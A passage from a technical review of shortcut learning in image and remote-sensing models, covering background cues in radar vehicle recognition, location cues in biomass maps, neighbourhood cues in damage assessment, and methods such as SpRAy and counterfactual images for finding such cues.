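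The fourth row of the table is a control. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred in the image, and the black square moves with them. If buses tended to be off-centre, for example, a network could identify them from the square's position. To test this, Shaya trained a network on the mask alone, with no radar image. It scored 5.2%, about twice the rate of guessing but far below 63.3%. The square was always the same size, so the network could not use it to infer the vehicle's size.

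As with Bissoto's covered skin lesions, these scores show that the ground predicts the vehicle, but not how much a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is visible. ATRNet-STAR's standard split also makes the background unusually informative. It divides the images at random, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The same patch of ground can therefore easily appear in both the training and test sets.

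Testing on new scenes better reflects how a system would be used. Shaya trained networks on vehicles standing on sandstone or bare soil, then tested them at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy on whole images was 96.8% for held-back images of the training scenes but 22.8% for the new scenes. Hiding most of the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, with a gain in all three. The background therefore lowered accuracy. The networks may have learned to associate particular ground with particular vehicles, but unfamiliar clutter could also have disrupted recognition even if they had learned no such shortcut.

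The background explains only part of the failure, since networks shown images with most of it removed still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. It may account for more than the eight-point gain, though, because the "vehicle only" images still showed a square 80 pixels wide. The median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of a typical square was still ground or shadow.

Accuracy also depends on the radar's angle. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, and 26% when it was 45° away. If a radar system did badly at a new site, its users could not assume that the ground was the cause.

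Findings differ somewhat on whether the background also does harm within MSTAR. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that networks did significantly better when trained on the vehicle alone. Shaya found almost no difference (98.5% against 99.1% for whole images), but used a different network and left more ground visible.

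### A foundation model for radar

The networks in the table had first trained on ordinary photographs. Training first on radar images did not reduce a network's ability to classify images with the vehicle removed. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a public foundation model that learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. It did about as well as the photograph-trained network on whole images from familiar scenes, and better with the vehicle removed, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

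Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background than the other network does. That may be right, but these scores again come from networks trained without the vehicle. On new scenes, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and the other network's by 8.0, a difference too small to settle the question. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a model to represent terrain well, but has not tested this.

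SARATR-X didn't solve the problem of new scenes either. It scored 16.8% on whole images, below the other network's 22.8%. The benchmark's creators, using different training settings, had found that SARATR-X scored higher.

All these results come from research models and one public model, tested on public benchmarks. They don't show that a radar system in military use has failed or relies on the ground.

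### Recognising the place

Models that make maps from satellite data can similarly rely on a site's location. To map the weight of wood in a forest, for example, researchers measure it at some sites, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and apply the model everywhere else. Nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern called *spatial autocorrelation*. If researchers choose their test sites at random, most will lie close to a training site. A model can then do well on the test by inferring roughly where a site is and predicting a value similar to those of nearby training sites.

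Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They trained a research model to predict forest biomass, the weight of the trees per hectare, for squares 1 km wide from nine satellite sensor measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. They tested it first on randomly chosen squares, then on whole clusters of squares kept out of training. R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for.

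| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random squares | 0.53 | 56.5 tonnes per hectare (19%) |
| Whole clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 tonnes per hectare (26%) |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | none | 82 tonnes per hectare (27.7%) |

On the separated clusters, the model did barely better than predicting the average for every square. In another test, the team removed all training data within a chosen distance of each test square. R² fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost to zero beyond 100 km. The team excluded test squares whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions alone don't explain the drop.

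The team then trained a model on only latitude and longitude, and it did about as well as the original at every distance. They also predicted each square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental data, with a typical error of about 25 km. The original model never received the coordinates, but it could have inferred the approximate location from the combination of rainfall, temperature and other readings.

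Location was decodable from the model's inputs. The equal scores and the collapse at a distance are together good evidence that location was a shortcut, though equal scores alone don't prove that two models work in the same way. A standard check would have missed this, because the model's errors in the random test showed no spatial pattern, which researchers often take as a sign that a model has no such problem.

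Location can also be decoded from newer, general-purpose models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, took the embeddings of 284 European solar farms from AlphaEarth and two versions of Tessera, which are foundation models for satellite data. A simple model predicted the farms' positions with an average error of 180 km from AlphaEarth's embeddings and 236 to 257 km from Tessera's. Random guessing gave an error of 1,350 km, but 81% of the farms were in Spain, so raw satellite readings are a better comparison. They gave an error of about 380 to 390 km. These results don't show that a map built on the embeddings uses location, and Zhang and colleagues note that location might be useful for tasks such as climate mapping.

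### How to test a map

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes a sharp reply to Ploton's study. In that 2021 paper, Wadoux and colleagues argued that researchers should never test maps by holding back whole regions, because this makes the model predict much farther from its training sites than the finished map requires, which exaggerates the error. But their simulations also showed, consistent with Ploton's study, that random tests make a map look far too accurate when the training sites are clustered.

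Wadoux and colleagues preferred a third method, choosing new sites at random across the whole mapped area and measuring them. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) explains that this gives a valid estimate of a map's accuracy whatever the model or its training data. But it can be impractical, and *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends separated tests for cases where nobody can collect such a sample. A review, *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023), cites a case in which random tests gave results up to 40% more optimistic than separated ones.

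As a compromise, Linnenbrink and colleagues propose that researchers measure how far the places on the map are from the nearest training site, then split their data so that the test sites are at similar distances from the training sites. This works much like a random test when the training sites are spread evenly across the map, and like a test on separate regions when the map covers a new region.

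This seems the most sensible approach when new measurements aren't possible, and it suggests that Ploton's two figures apply to different parts of the map. The forest plots were clustered in logging concessions, with large unsampled gaps between them. An R² of 0.53 is reasonable right beside the plots but much too high for the gaps.

Whether location is a spurious cue depends on how the model is used. A model that recognises the place can be adequate for filling small gaps between measured sites, but it will fail in a region with no measurements and may also miss changes over time. If loggers thin a forest, for example, a model that relies on location could keep predicting the old biomass.

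### Overlapping patches in crop maps

In crop mapping, splitting pixels at random into training and test sets can let the training images overlap with the test images. Many crop and land-cover classifiers label one pixel at a time, using a small patch around it as input. If the patch is 7 by 7 pixels, the patches of two side-by-side pixels share 42 of their 49 pixels. In a fully labelled field where 30% of pixels are randomly chosen for training, about 94% of the test pixels will have at least one training pixel among their eight neighbours.

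Dabo, Linardi and Paris (2026), in *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, measured the effect on three public benchmarks. Each is a single aerial scene recorded in a hundred or more narrow bands of light. They compared models trained and tested on a random split with models trained on one side of the scene and tested on the other, with a strip left between the two sides so that no patches overlapped. The table shows the range of accuracy for five research models.

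| Scene | Random split | Separated split |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines (crops and other land cover) | 95–100% | 39–65% |
| Salinas (crops and other land cover) | 99–100% | 82–86% |
| Pavia University (urban land cover) | 99–100% | 63–70% |

The largest drop in accuracy was from 96% to 39%. The models trained on a larger share of the data in the separated split, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the drop. But the two sides of a scene may differ in soil or moisture, so some of the drop may reflect a harder task rather than the removal of the overlap.

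Dabo and colleagues also tested whether the models used the pixel they were supposed to label, by setting that central pixel to zero and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. Confidence fell consistently for models trained with the separated split but barely changed for those trained with the random split, which suggests that the latter relied on the surrounding pixels. Those pixels can be a useful cue, because the pixels around a point in a wheat field are usually wheat too, but they can mislead a model at the edges of fields and in small plots, where they may be a different crop.

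### Maps that people use

None of the cases in this section involves an operational map in which someone found a spurious cue after its release and confirmed it on the product itself. One reason may be that few people have looked. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black-Box*, counted about 70 times as many papers on machine learning in remote sensing as papers that try to explain how the models reach their answers.

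Researchers have used two public maps of carbon in tropical forests, published in 2011 and 2012, to estimate greenhouse gas emissions. The maps show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues think both probably suffered from the flaw their study had demonstrated. The maps' training data came from laser measurements 170 m apart along a satellite's track, with tens of kilometres between tracks, so random test sites would usually have been close to training sites. Ploton's team could not check this because the makers had not released those data. They say the maps would, if so, be no better than simple interpolation between the laser measurements, but they don't say the maps are wrong.

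Newer maps can also be hard to check. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data*, a public product covering four years between 2017 and 2023, compares averages over larger areas with forest inventories, but states that nobody can quantify the accuracy of individual pixels.

A published global map of soil nematodes came from a model with 73 predictors and a reported R² of 0.86 on randomly held-out data. Ploton and colleagues used the same data to test a model given only the coordinates, and it reached 0.8. This is moderate evidence that the published model depended on location, and a good reason not to treat its predictors as causes of where the worms live.

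Researchers have proposed using satellite-based wealth maps to guide public policy. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that such maps are worse at separating rich from poor within cities, or within the countryside, than across a whole country. A model that mostly distinguished cities from villages would produce this pattern, much as Zech's pneumonia network scored higher on two hospitals combined than on either one alone. But a subgroup difference like this is weak evidence of a shortcut, because wealth may vary less within cities, which would make the task harder for any model.

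The strongest evidence concerns models that assess building damage after a disaster. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on xBD, a public benchmark of satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. One had won the xView2 competition, which used the same data. Damaged buildings usually stand near other damaged buildings, so a model can score well by judging the surrounding buildings instead of the building itself. Only 3.6% of the test buildings clearly differed from their neighbours, and each model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

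To find out why, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of the images and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods. They reported results for seven of the models, leaving out floods. The models classified as damaged 73% to 87% of intact buildings moved among badly damaged ones, but only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings moved among intact ones. The models also classified as damaged 56% to 89% of sites where the team had removed the building.

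Pasting can leave visible edges, but the team controlled for this with a classifier that received only the building and a narrow rim around it. Its answers hardly changed after the move, so the pasted buildings remained recognisable. This is strong evidence that the seven models use the neighbourhood as a shortcut. But the same classifier still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, so isolated damage must also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

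Floods are an exception because the benchmark defines flood damage partly by the water around a building, so using the surroundings to detect it is not a shortcut.

The models don't need to depend on the neighbourhood this heavily. Guo and colleagues combined each one with two small networks, one that received only the building and another trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. The combined models wrongly switched from "intact" to "damaged" on 40% to 69% fewer of the relocated intact buildings, and overall accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

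A related tool has been used in real disasters. AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence* describes xView II, a prototype that the US Defense Department's innovation unit tested before a planned operational version. According to Risk and Resilience Hub, the department's xView2 tool supported search and rescue teams after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and had already been used for wildfires and floods. Guo's results for the competition winner apply to this tool only if it ran a similar model, and neither account identifies the model.

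Microsoft's system was also used in a disaster response. In *Turkey Earthquake Report*, Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe giving Turkey's disaster agency damage estimates for individual buildings in four cities, based on images from the first three days after the earthquake. When CrisisReady (2025) introduced a study of the Microsoft model and a Google model used in the same response, it noted that little had been published about how accurate such models are in real settings or what causes their errors.

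The earthquake damage in the town of İslahiye is also useful for checking for this shortcut. Guo and colleagues found that 75 of 176 damaged or destroyed buildings there (43%) stood among intact neighbours, compared with 10% in the benchmark's disasters other than floods. A tool that judged the street instead of the building could therefore miss many more damaged buildings in İslahiye than its benchmark score would suggest.

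## How were the cues discovered?

Guo and colleagues first noticed that the damage models missed ruined buildings among intact ones, and then moved buildings around in the images to find out why. In many of the other cases, too, one method raised a suspicion and another confirmed it. Some of these methods only require running the model on chosen images, while others require its weights or training data, which developers may refuse to share.

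### Testing a model from the outside

An external test requires only the model's outputs on labelled images from a new source. A drop in the score, as with Zech's pneumonia networks, doesn't identify the cause, and a good score may only mean that both sets of images contain the same cue, as the skin cancer collections apparently did. Howard's and Ploton's teams instead held back whole hospitals or regions of a single dataset. This version of the test also requires the training data, because they had to train new models.

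A subgroup comparison also works with outputs alone, but someone has to label every test image for the suspected feature, as a radiologist did for chest drains. Images with and without the feature usually differ in other ways, which can confound the comparison.

Comparing a model's performance with and without a suspected cue can mislead when the cue tends to appear alongside something else. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. How well a neural network found horses seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a show-jumping hurdle. But attribution maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle. Horses near hurdles tend to be in mid-jump, so the comparison had probably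 measured the effect of the pose. Matching the groups, as Badgeley's team did for hip fractures, removes such differences only if someone has recorded them.

A paired-image test, like the one of surgical ink on Moleanalyzer-pro, avoids the problem because both images show the same case. It gives the best evidence available without access to the weights, and a hospital could run it on a product it has bought. But it only tests the cue that the investigator chose, so Winkler's team had to think of ink before pasting it onto images of melanomas.

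Investigators can run a masking test, like those on MSTAR's vehicles and on moles, without first guessing the cue, but they may still be unable to name it afterwards. Masking also can't isolate a cue that lies on the object itself. For example, blacking out a tumour on a tissue slide removes the hospital's stain from that area along with the cancer.

### The horse and the copyright tag

An attribution map requires the model's weights, at least for the most common methods. One such method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. It starts with the final score and works backwards through the network. Suppose the score is 10, and two units in the layer before contributed 8 and 2 to it. They receive 8 and 2 points of "relevance", and each divides its points among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In symbols,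 unit *i* receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance that unit *j* has already received. The total stays at 10 all the way back to the pixels, so each pixel ends up with a share of the score.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used this method to compare two research models, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches from across the picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two models were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

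The network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom-left corner of the picture, which had a small copyright tag. When Bach and colleagues averaged the maps over many horse pictures, the corner still stood out. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues later found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from an online archive of horse photographs. They edited the tag out of one picture, and the classifier no longer found a horse. Then they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier found a horse there. This is strong evidence that the classifier used the tag, though it doesn't measure how often the tag determined its answer.

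The tag was fairly easy to find this way because it was small, visible and common. An auditor who reads the maps for ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If only one picture in a hundred contained the cue, the auditor would need to read about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) so that people wouldn't have to read every map. It groups similar maps together, and a person then examines a few from each group. It works as follows:

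1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink each map to a coarse grid. The team used 20 by 20 squares, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the handful of maps most like it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many separate groups there are.
5. Look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

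The fourth step uses standard spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 wherever two maps have a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the others. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are small instead of zero. For example, a sudden jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups.

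SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs into four groups. In one group the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. The maps in the other two groups highlighted the copyright tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag did not produce separate groups when the team clustered the photographs themselves or the neural network's maps, so the tag groups reflected how this classifier worked.

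People found the horse tag by looking at individual maps four years before SpRAy, which often gets the credit. SpRAy's more impressive discovery was that the neural network, which had seemed much the sounder of the two models, had learned to use smooth blue bands at the edges of images as a sign of an aeroplane. The network only accepts square images, so the developers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels along the border. Aeroplane photographs tend to have plain blue sky at the edges, so repeating those pixels produced the bands.

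The team had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this cue. Once they knew about it, they changed how they filled out the images, and the network's output changed a good deal, which is strong evidence of a shortcut that nobody had suspected. The developers' own software had created the cue, so checking only the original photographs would not have revealed it.

Medical datasets are usually less favourable to SpRAy than a horse archive. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested it on small datasets with a very strong spurious cue. Most of the experiments used 800 images for training and 200 for choosing between versions of a model. In one setup, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. Each kind of exception, such as a non-smiling face with the watermark that usually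 went with smiles, appeared in only eight training images.

Many methods for correcting a shortcut require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran such methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They concluded that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. That makes sense, since eight maps can hardly form a distinct group, whereas the horse tag appeared in a fifth of the pictures.

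Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that most consistently improved the models, did not need these labels. It generates altered images that change the model's answer, and an expert, or another model standing in for one, judges whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. Bender helped invent this method, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The study also found it hard to tell whether any correction had worked, because the 200 images held back for this purpose included only two exceptions of each kind, so a single image could move a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

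### Cues that cover the whole image

An attribution map can pick out a tag because the tag occupies only a few pixels, but it can miss a photograph's tint or a scanner's noise, which affect every pixel slightly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mole covers a tenth of an image and adds 4 points to the model's score, while a pink tint adds 1 point. If the map spreads each contribution evenly over the pixels responsible, the mole will be about 40 times as bright as the surrounding skin. The map then looks almost the same as one from a model that relies only on the mole, even though the tint supplies a fifth of the score.

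The problem is worse when the cue and the object overlap. A bright patch over a tumour could mean that the model responded to the shape of the cells or to the shade of pink in the hospital's stain, and the attribution map looks the same in both cases. DeGrave and colleagues think that attribution maps would probably have missed most of the features they found in skin cancer classifiers, including sound ones such as the number of colours in a lesion. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the maps did poorly when the cue was a blurred background.

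SpRAy can help separate cues that cover the same pixels. Delzer and Bender explain that it can group maps from the deeper layers of a network, where a colour cast and a background texture may activate different units. However, a person can't view those maps as pictures and has to work out what a group means from the original images, where a cue such as scanner noise may not be visible.

### Altering an image until the answer changes

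Counterfactual images don't have this weakness, because software can make a whole picture pinker as well as darken a mole. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation by progressive exaggeration, which trains a second network, the generator, to redraw a picture so that the classifier gives it a chosen score. The ten target scores range from 0.05 to 0.95, so the generator can redraw the same mole in steps from "benign" to "malignant".

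The team needed each classifier's weights because the generator learns by tracing how small changes in the pixels affect the score. For the two phone apps, they extracted the networks from the Android installation files, rebuilt them in their own software, and checked the copies. On 1,000 test images, the scores from Scanoma's copy correlated at 0.99 with the original's.

Training rewards the generator for three things:

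- **A realistic picture.** Another network, the discriminator, tries to tell the generator's pictures from real ones.
- **The right score.** The classifier's output for the new picture should match the target.
- **A way back.** Feeding the altered picture into the generator again, with the original score as the target, should roughly restore the original picture. This discourages needless changes.

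DeGrave and colleagues changed the method's realism test. In the published version, the discriminator compared each altered picture with real pictures that had a similar score. Suppose most of the high-scoring photographs included a ruler, but the classifier's score did not depend on rulers. The generator might still add rulers to make its high-scoring pictures look typical, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on them. In the new version, the discriminator compares the altered picture with real pictures of every score, so the generator gains much less by adding irrelevant features.

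The team discarded pairs with visible flaws and pairs that had not crossed the classifier's threshold, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each of the five classifiers. Two dermatologists then reviewed the benign and malignant versions of each image side by side, without knowing which was which. Pairs from different classifiers appeared in random order.

The dermatologists first chose which version in each pair looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had reviewed 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the work, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

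One altered picture may contain several changes, so a feature that doctors often mention still needs a separate test. The team could test colour separately, but had no reliable way to change a feature such as an irregular pigment network alone.

Doctors can also describe only the changes they notice. If a classifier relied on scanner noise, the generator might alter the noise, but the two pictures would look identical to the dermatologists. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could hide patterns unique to AI.

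### Can a tool find a cue that nobody suspects?

Most of these methods work only if the investigator already suspects a particular cue. The investigator has to choose which mark to paste for a paired-image test, or which feature to label for a subgroup comparison. Even with attribution maps, which seem more open-ended, the investigator has to decide which images to look at and recognise that a highlighted patch shouldn't matter.

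Adebayo and colleagues measured how much this prior knowledge matters in their experiments with planted cues. They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores for four mapping methods on images that contained the tag.

| Task | Models that relied on the tag | Models that ignored the tag |
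|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

If the maps were reliable, the last column would be close to zero. For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly in models that ignored it as in models that depended on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to run a paired-image test, but the maps are not reliable enough to replace that test.

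In an experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had no explanation of its answers, the median rating was 4. Among people who didn't know about possible cues, all three types of explanation lowered the median to 3, so they became somewhat warier but did not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had heard about the cues and also had a tool that measured how sensitive the model was to named concepts. People who had heard about the cues but were given attribution maps gave a median rating of 3.

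Some newer methods still start from a suspected cue but test the suspicion more precisely. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which tests whether a model relies on features linked to a patient characteristic such as sex. OSCAR uses three models: the one under audit, one trained on the same task with data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and one trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each model, and compares the first two models' rankings with the sex model's. If the audited model's ranking is the closer match, that suggests a shortcut.

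In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, OSCAR's measures tracked how strongly the label and the characteristic were correlated in training. It can also locate a cue that people can't see, which is an advantage over reading maps by eye. But the auditor needs the training data, must train two extra models and must name the characteristic at the start, so an audit for sex won't reveal that a model relies on a cue from the scanner. Achara and colleagues accept that the evidence is also indirect, because two models can use the same region for different reasons.

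### Trying 20,000 words

Another approach is to test so many possible cues that the auditor doesn't need to choose which ones to test. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for models that take images and text and reply in words. They started with the 20,000 most common English words and added medical terms. A separate model, trained to match images with captions, scored how well each word fitted each image.

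The next step finds a direction in the audited model's internal representation that corresponds to each word. This would only show that the concept is decodable, so the method also calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability that the model answers "malignant". It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps only the words whose effect passes a strict statistical test, because some of the 20,000 candidates would otherwise look important by luck.

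Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on simple drawings, using models they had trained to rely to varying degrees on features such as colour or shape. For six of eight pairs of features, the method's scores correlated well (above 0.6) with the effect of changing the feature. It failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom). Attribution maps handle position well, so the two methods complement each other.

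They also designed an experiment to mislead simpler audits, which only check whether a concept goes with the model's answers. Suppose a model correctly looks for cloudy lungs and ignores side markers. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where most pneumonia patients have a certain marker, the marker will go with the answer "pneumonia", and the audit will wrongly blame the marker. In the experiment, a feature went with one answer during training and with the opposite answer in the audit images. Visual concept ranking got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of 60 runs. The simpler approach got it right in 18%, worse than guessing, which would have scored about 50%.

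The researchers then asked OpenFlamingo, a family of public models, whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the top concepts for one version were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin. When the researchers looked at the images that best matched these concepts, they saw blue and purple surgical ink.

How much the ink mattered also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, ink counted towards "malignant" for both lighter and darker skin. With examples, it did so only for darker skin. The researchers checked this by drawing purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. This is strong evidence, so an audit of such a model may apply only to the prompt the auditor used.

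Adding the examples also made the model more accurate on darker skin and less accurate on lighter skin. If ink was a good predictor in these photographs, losing it could explain the lower accuracy on lighter skin, but the study doesn't establish this.

A larger OpenFlamingo model was less likely to answer "malignant" when the background was a face, neck or scalp. This test was weaker because the researchers compared one set of generated pictures with another, and a face differs from plain skin in many ways. For chest X-rays, the concept "wiring" turned out to mean pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut for telling normal from abnormal X-rays, though a pacemaker is arguably itself a sign of abnormality.

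The search was open-ended, since nobody had specified ink as a cue to look for. But people still had to realise that "tattoo" meant ink, and the method can only find cues that the captioning model can recognise and that a word on the list roughly describes. Scanner noise probably meets neither condition. The method also needs access to the audited model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on commercial models that are only available over the internet. For those, an auditor would have to compare concepts with the model's answers, and might blame a cue that the model doesn't use.

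### Noticing something odd

Doctors came to suspect rulers and chest drains by looking at the images and drawing on what they knew about how their colleagues take such pictures. This method requires only the images and the model's answers. It proves very little by itself and misses cues that people can't see, but it often suggests which cue to test with paired images.

Access also affected which deployed products researchers could examine. The tests on Moleanalyzer-pro needed only its outputs. Researchers could audit the two phone apps more deeply because the installation files contained the model weights.

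The table lists the main cases by what first pointed to a problem and gives the most direct test that followed. In the beer study, researchers instead trained models on a task that should be impossible to solve from knee X-rays.

| Cue and system | First route of discovery | Most direct test since |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia networks | External test | Changing how strongly hospital and pneumonia correlated in training |
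| Side markers, in COVID-19 networks | External test, then attribution maps | Swapping the markers |
| Hospital's slide preparation, in tumour networks | External test (hospitals kept apart) | Checking for the expected errors at one hospital |
| Location, in forest biomass maps | External test (regions held back) | Training a model on coordinates alone |
| Surrounding pixels, in crop maps | External test (sides of a scene kept apart) | Blanking the central pixel |
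| Patient and hospital variables, in hip fracture networks | Subgroup comparison (matched patients) | None |
| Other tumour features, in mutation predictors | Subgroup comparison | None |
| Neighbouring buildings, in damage models | Subgroup comparison | Moving the buildings |
| Surgical ink and scale bars, in Moleanalyzer-pro | Paired-image test | The same test |
| Scanner, in an *EGFR* mutation predictor | Paired-image test | The same test |
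| Skin around the mole, in research models | Masking test | None on a model trained with the mole visible |
| Ground around vehicles, in radar networks | Masking test | Replacing the ground with other ground |
| Copyright tag, in a horse classifier | Attribution maps | Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car |
| Border filling, in an aeroplane classifier | Attribution maps grouped by SpRAy | Changing how the border is filled |
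| Image tint, in skin cancer classifiers | Counterfactual images | Shifting the colours |
| Surgical ink, in OpenFlamingo | Visual concept ranking | Adding purple dots |
| Chest drains, in a copy of CheXNet | A radiologist noticed | Comparing untreated patients with controls who had tubes |
| Rulers, in the Stanford skin cancer model | Developers noticed | None |
| Clinic and equipment, in the knee X-ray models | A deliberately implausible task | Trying to remove each cue |

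## How long did discovery take?

The copyright tag on PASCAL VOC's horse photographs went unreported for about eight years, while someone reported the chest drains in the NIH's X-rays within three months. These times to discovery run from release to the first public report, and both events are harder to date than they sound.

### When the clock starts and stops

NIH Clinical Center (2017) announced the release of ChestX-ray14 on 27 September 2017, and according to AuntMinnie's *NIH opens massive x-ray database to propel AI research*, the full collection was available to download as of that day. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner later published a blog post about problems in the dataset. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints some of the post's images and gives its web address, which contains the date 18 December 2017, 82 days after the release.

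The post described the images, not a model. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, credit the post with the observation that many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients already treated with a drain. They trained their own network and published a heat map in which the strongest response was on the drain. They first posted their paper in March 2018 and revised it in January 2019, so this evidence appeared about 6 to 16 months after the release. In September 2019, Oakden-Rayner's team reported the gap in performance between patients with and without drains. Discovery therefore took 82 days if it means first describing the cue, and about two years if it means measuring the cue's effect on a model.

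The measured delay depends just as much on the starting point. Counting from a dataset's release measures how long a flaw sat in public data, but a hospital that bought a product cares about the date the product went on sale.

| Clock starts at | Chest drains | Surgical ink |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset release | 82 days (ChestX-ray14) | Does not apply (private training images) |
| Model publication | About a month (CheXNet) | About a year (prototype of Moleanalyzer-pro) |
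| Market entry | Does not apply (no product) | 7 months to 2.6 years (Moleanalyzer-pro) |

The last range is wide because the date Moleanalyzer-pro entered the market is unconfirmed. The product timeline in FotoFinder's *AI that Thinks Ahead* puts it in 2017. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2020) describe the network as developed in 2018, and FotoFinder's January 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Revolutionizes Skin Cancer Detection*, calls it "new expert software". These dates may refer to different events, such as the first version of the software, the finished network and the marketing campaign. Haenssle, Fink and colleagues also report in *Man against machine reloaded* that researchers tested a prototype in an earlier study.

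The ink study ran from August to November 2018, and *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* appeared online on 14 August 2019. If sales began in January 2019, the researchers finished their tests before any clinic could buy the product, but clinics could have used it for seven months before the result was public.

### Eleven dated cases

Each interval in the table runs from the release of the dataset or system named in that row to the first public description of the cue, even if proof came later. The table leaves out research models such as Zech's pneumonia networks, whose developers reported the cue in the same paper as the model. Their interval is zero, which is not evidence of how long an unsuspected cue can last.

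| Cue and system | Deployment level | Release | First public report | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains, ChestX-ray14 | Public benchmark | 27 September 2017 | 18 December 2017 | 82 days |
| Side markers, COVID-19 networks | Research model | 2020 | 2020 | Under a year |
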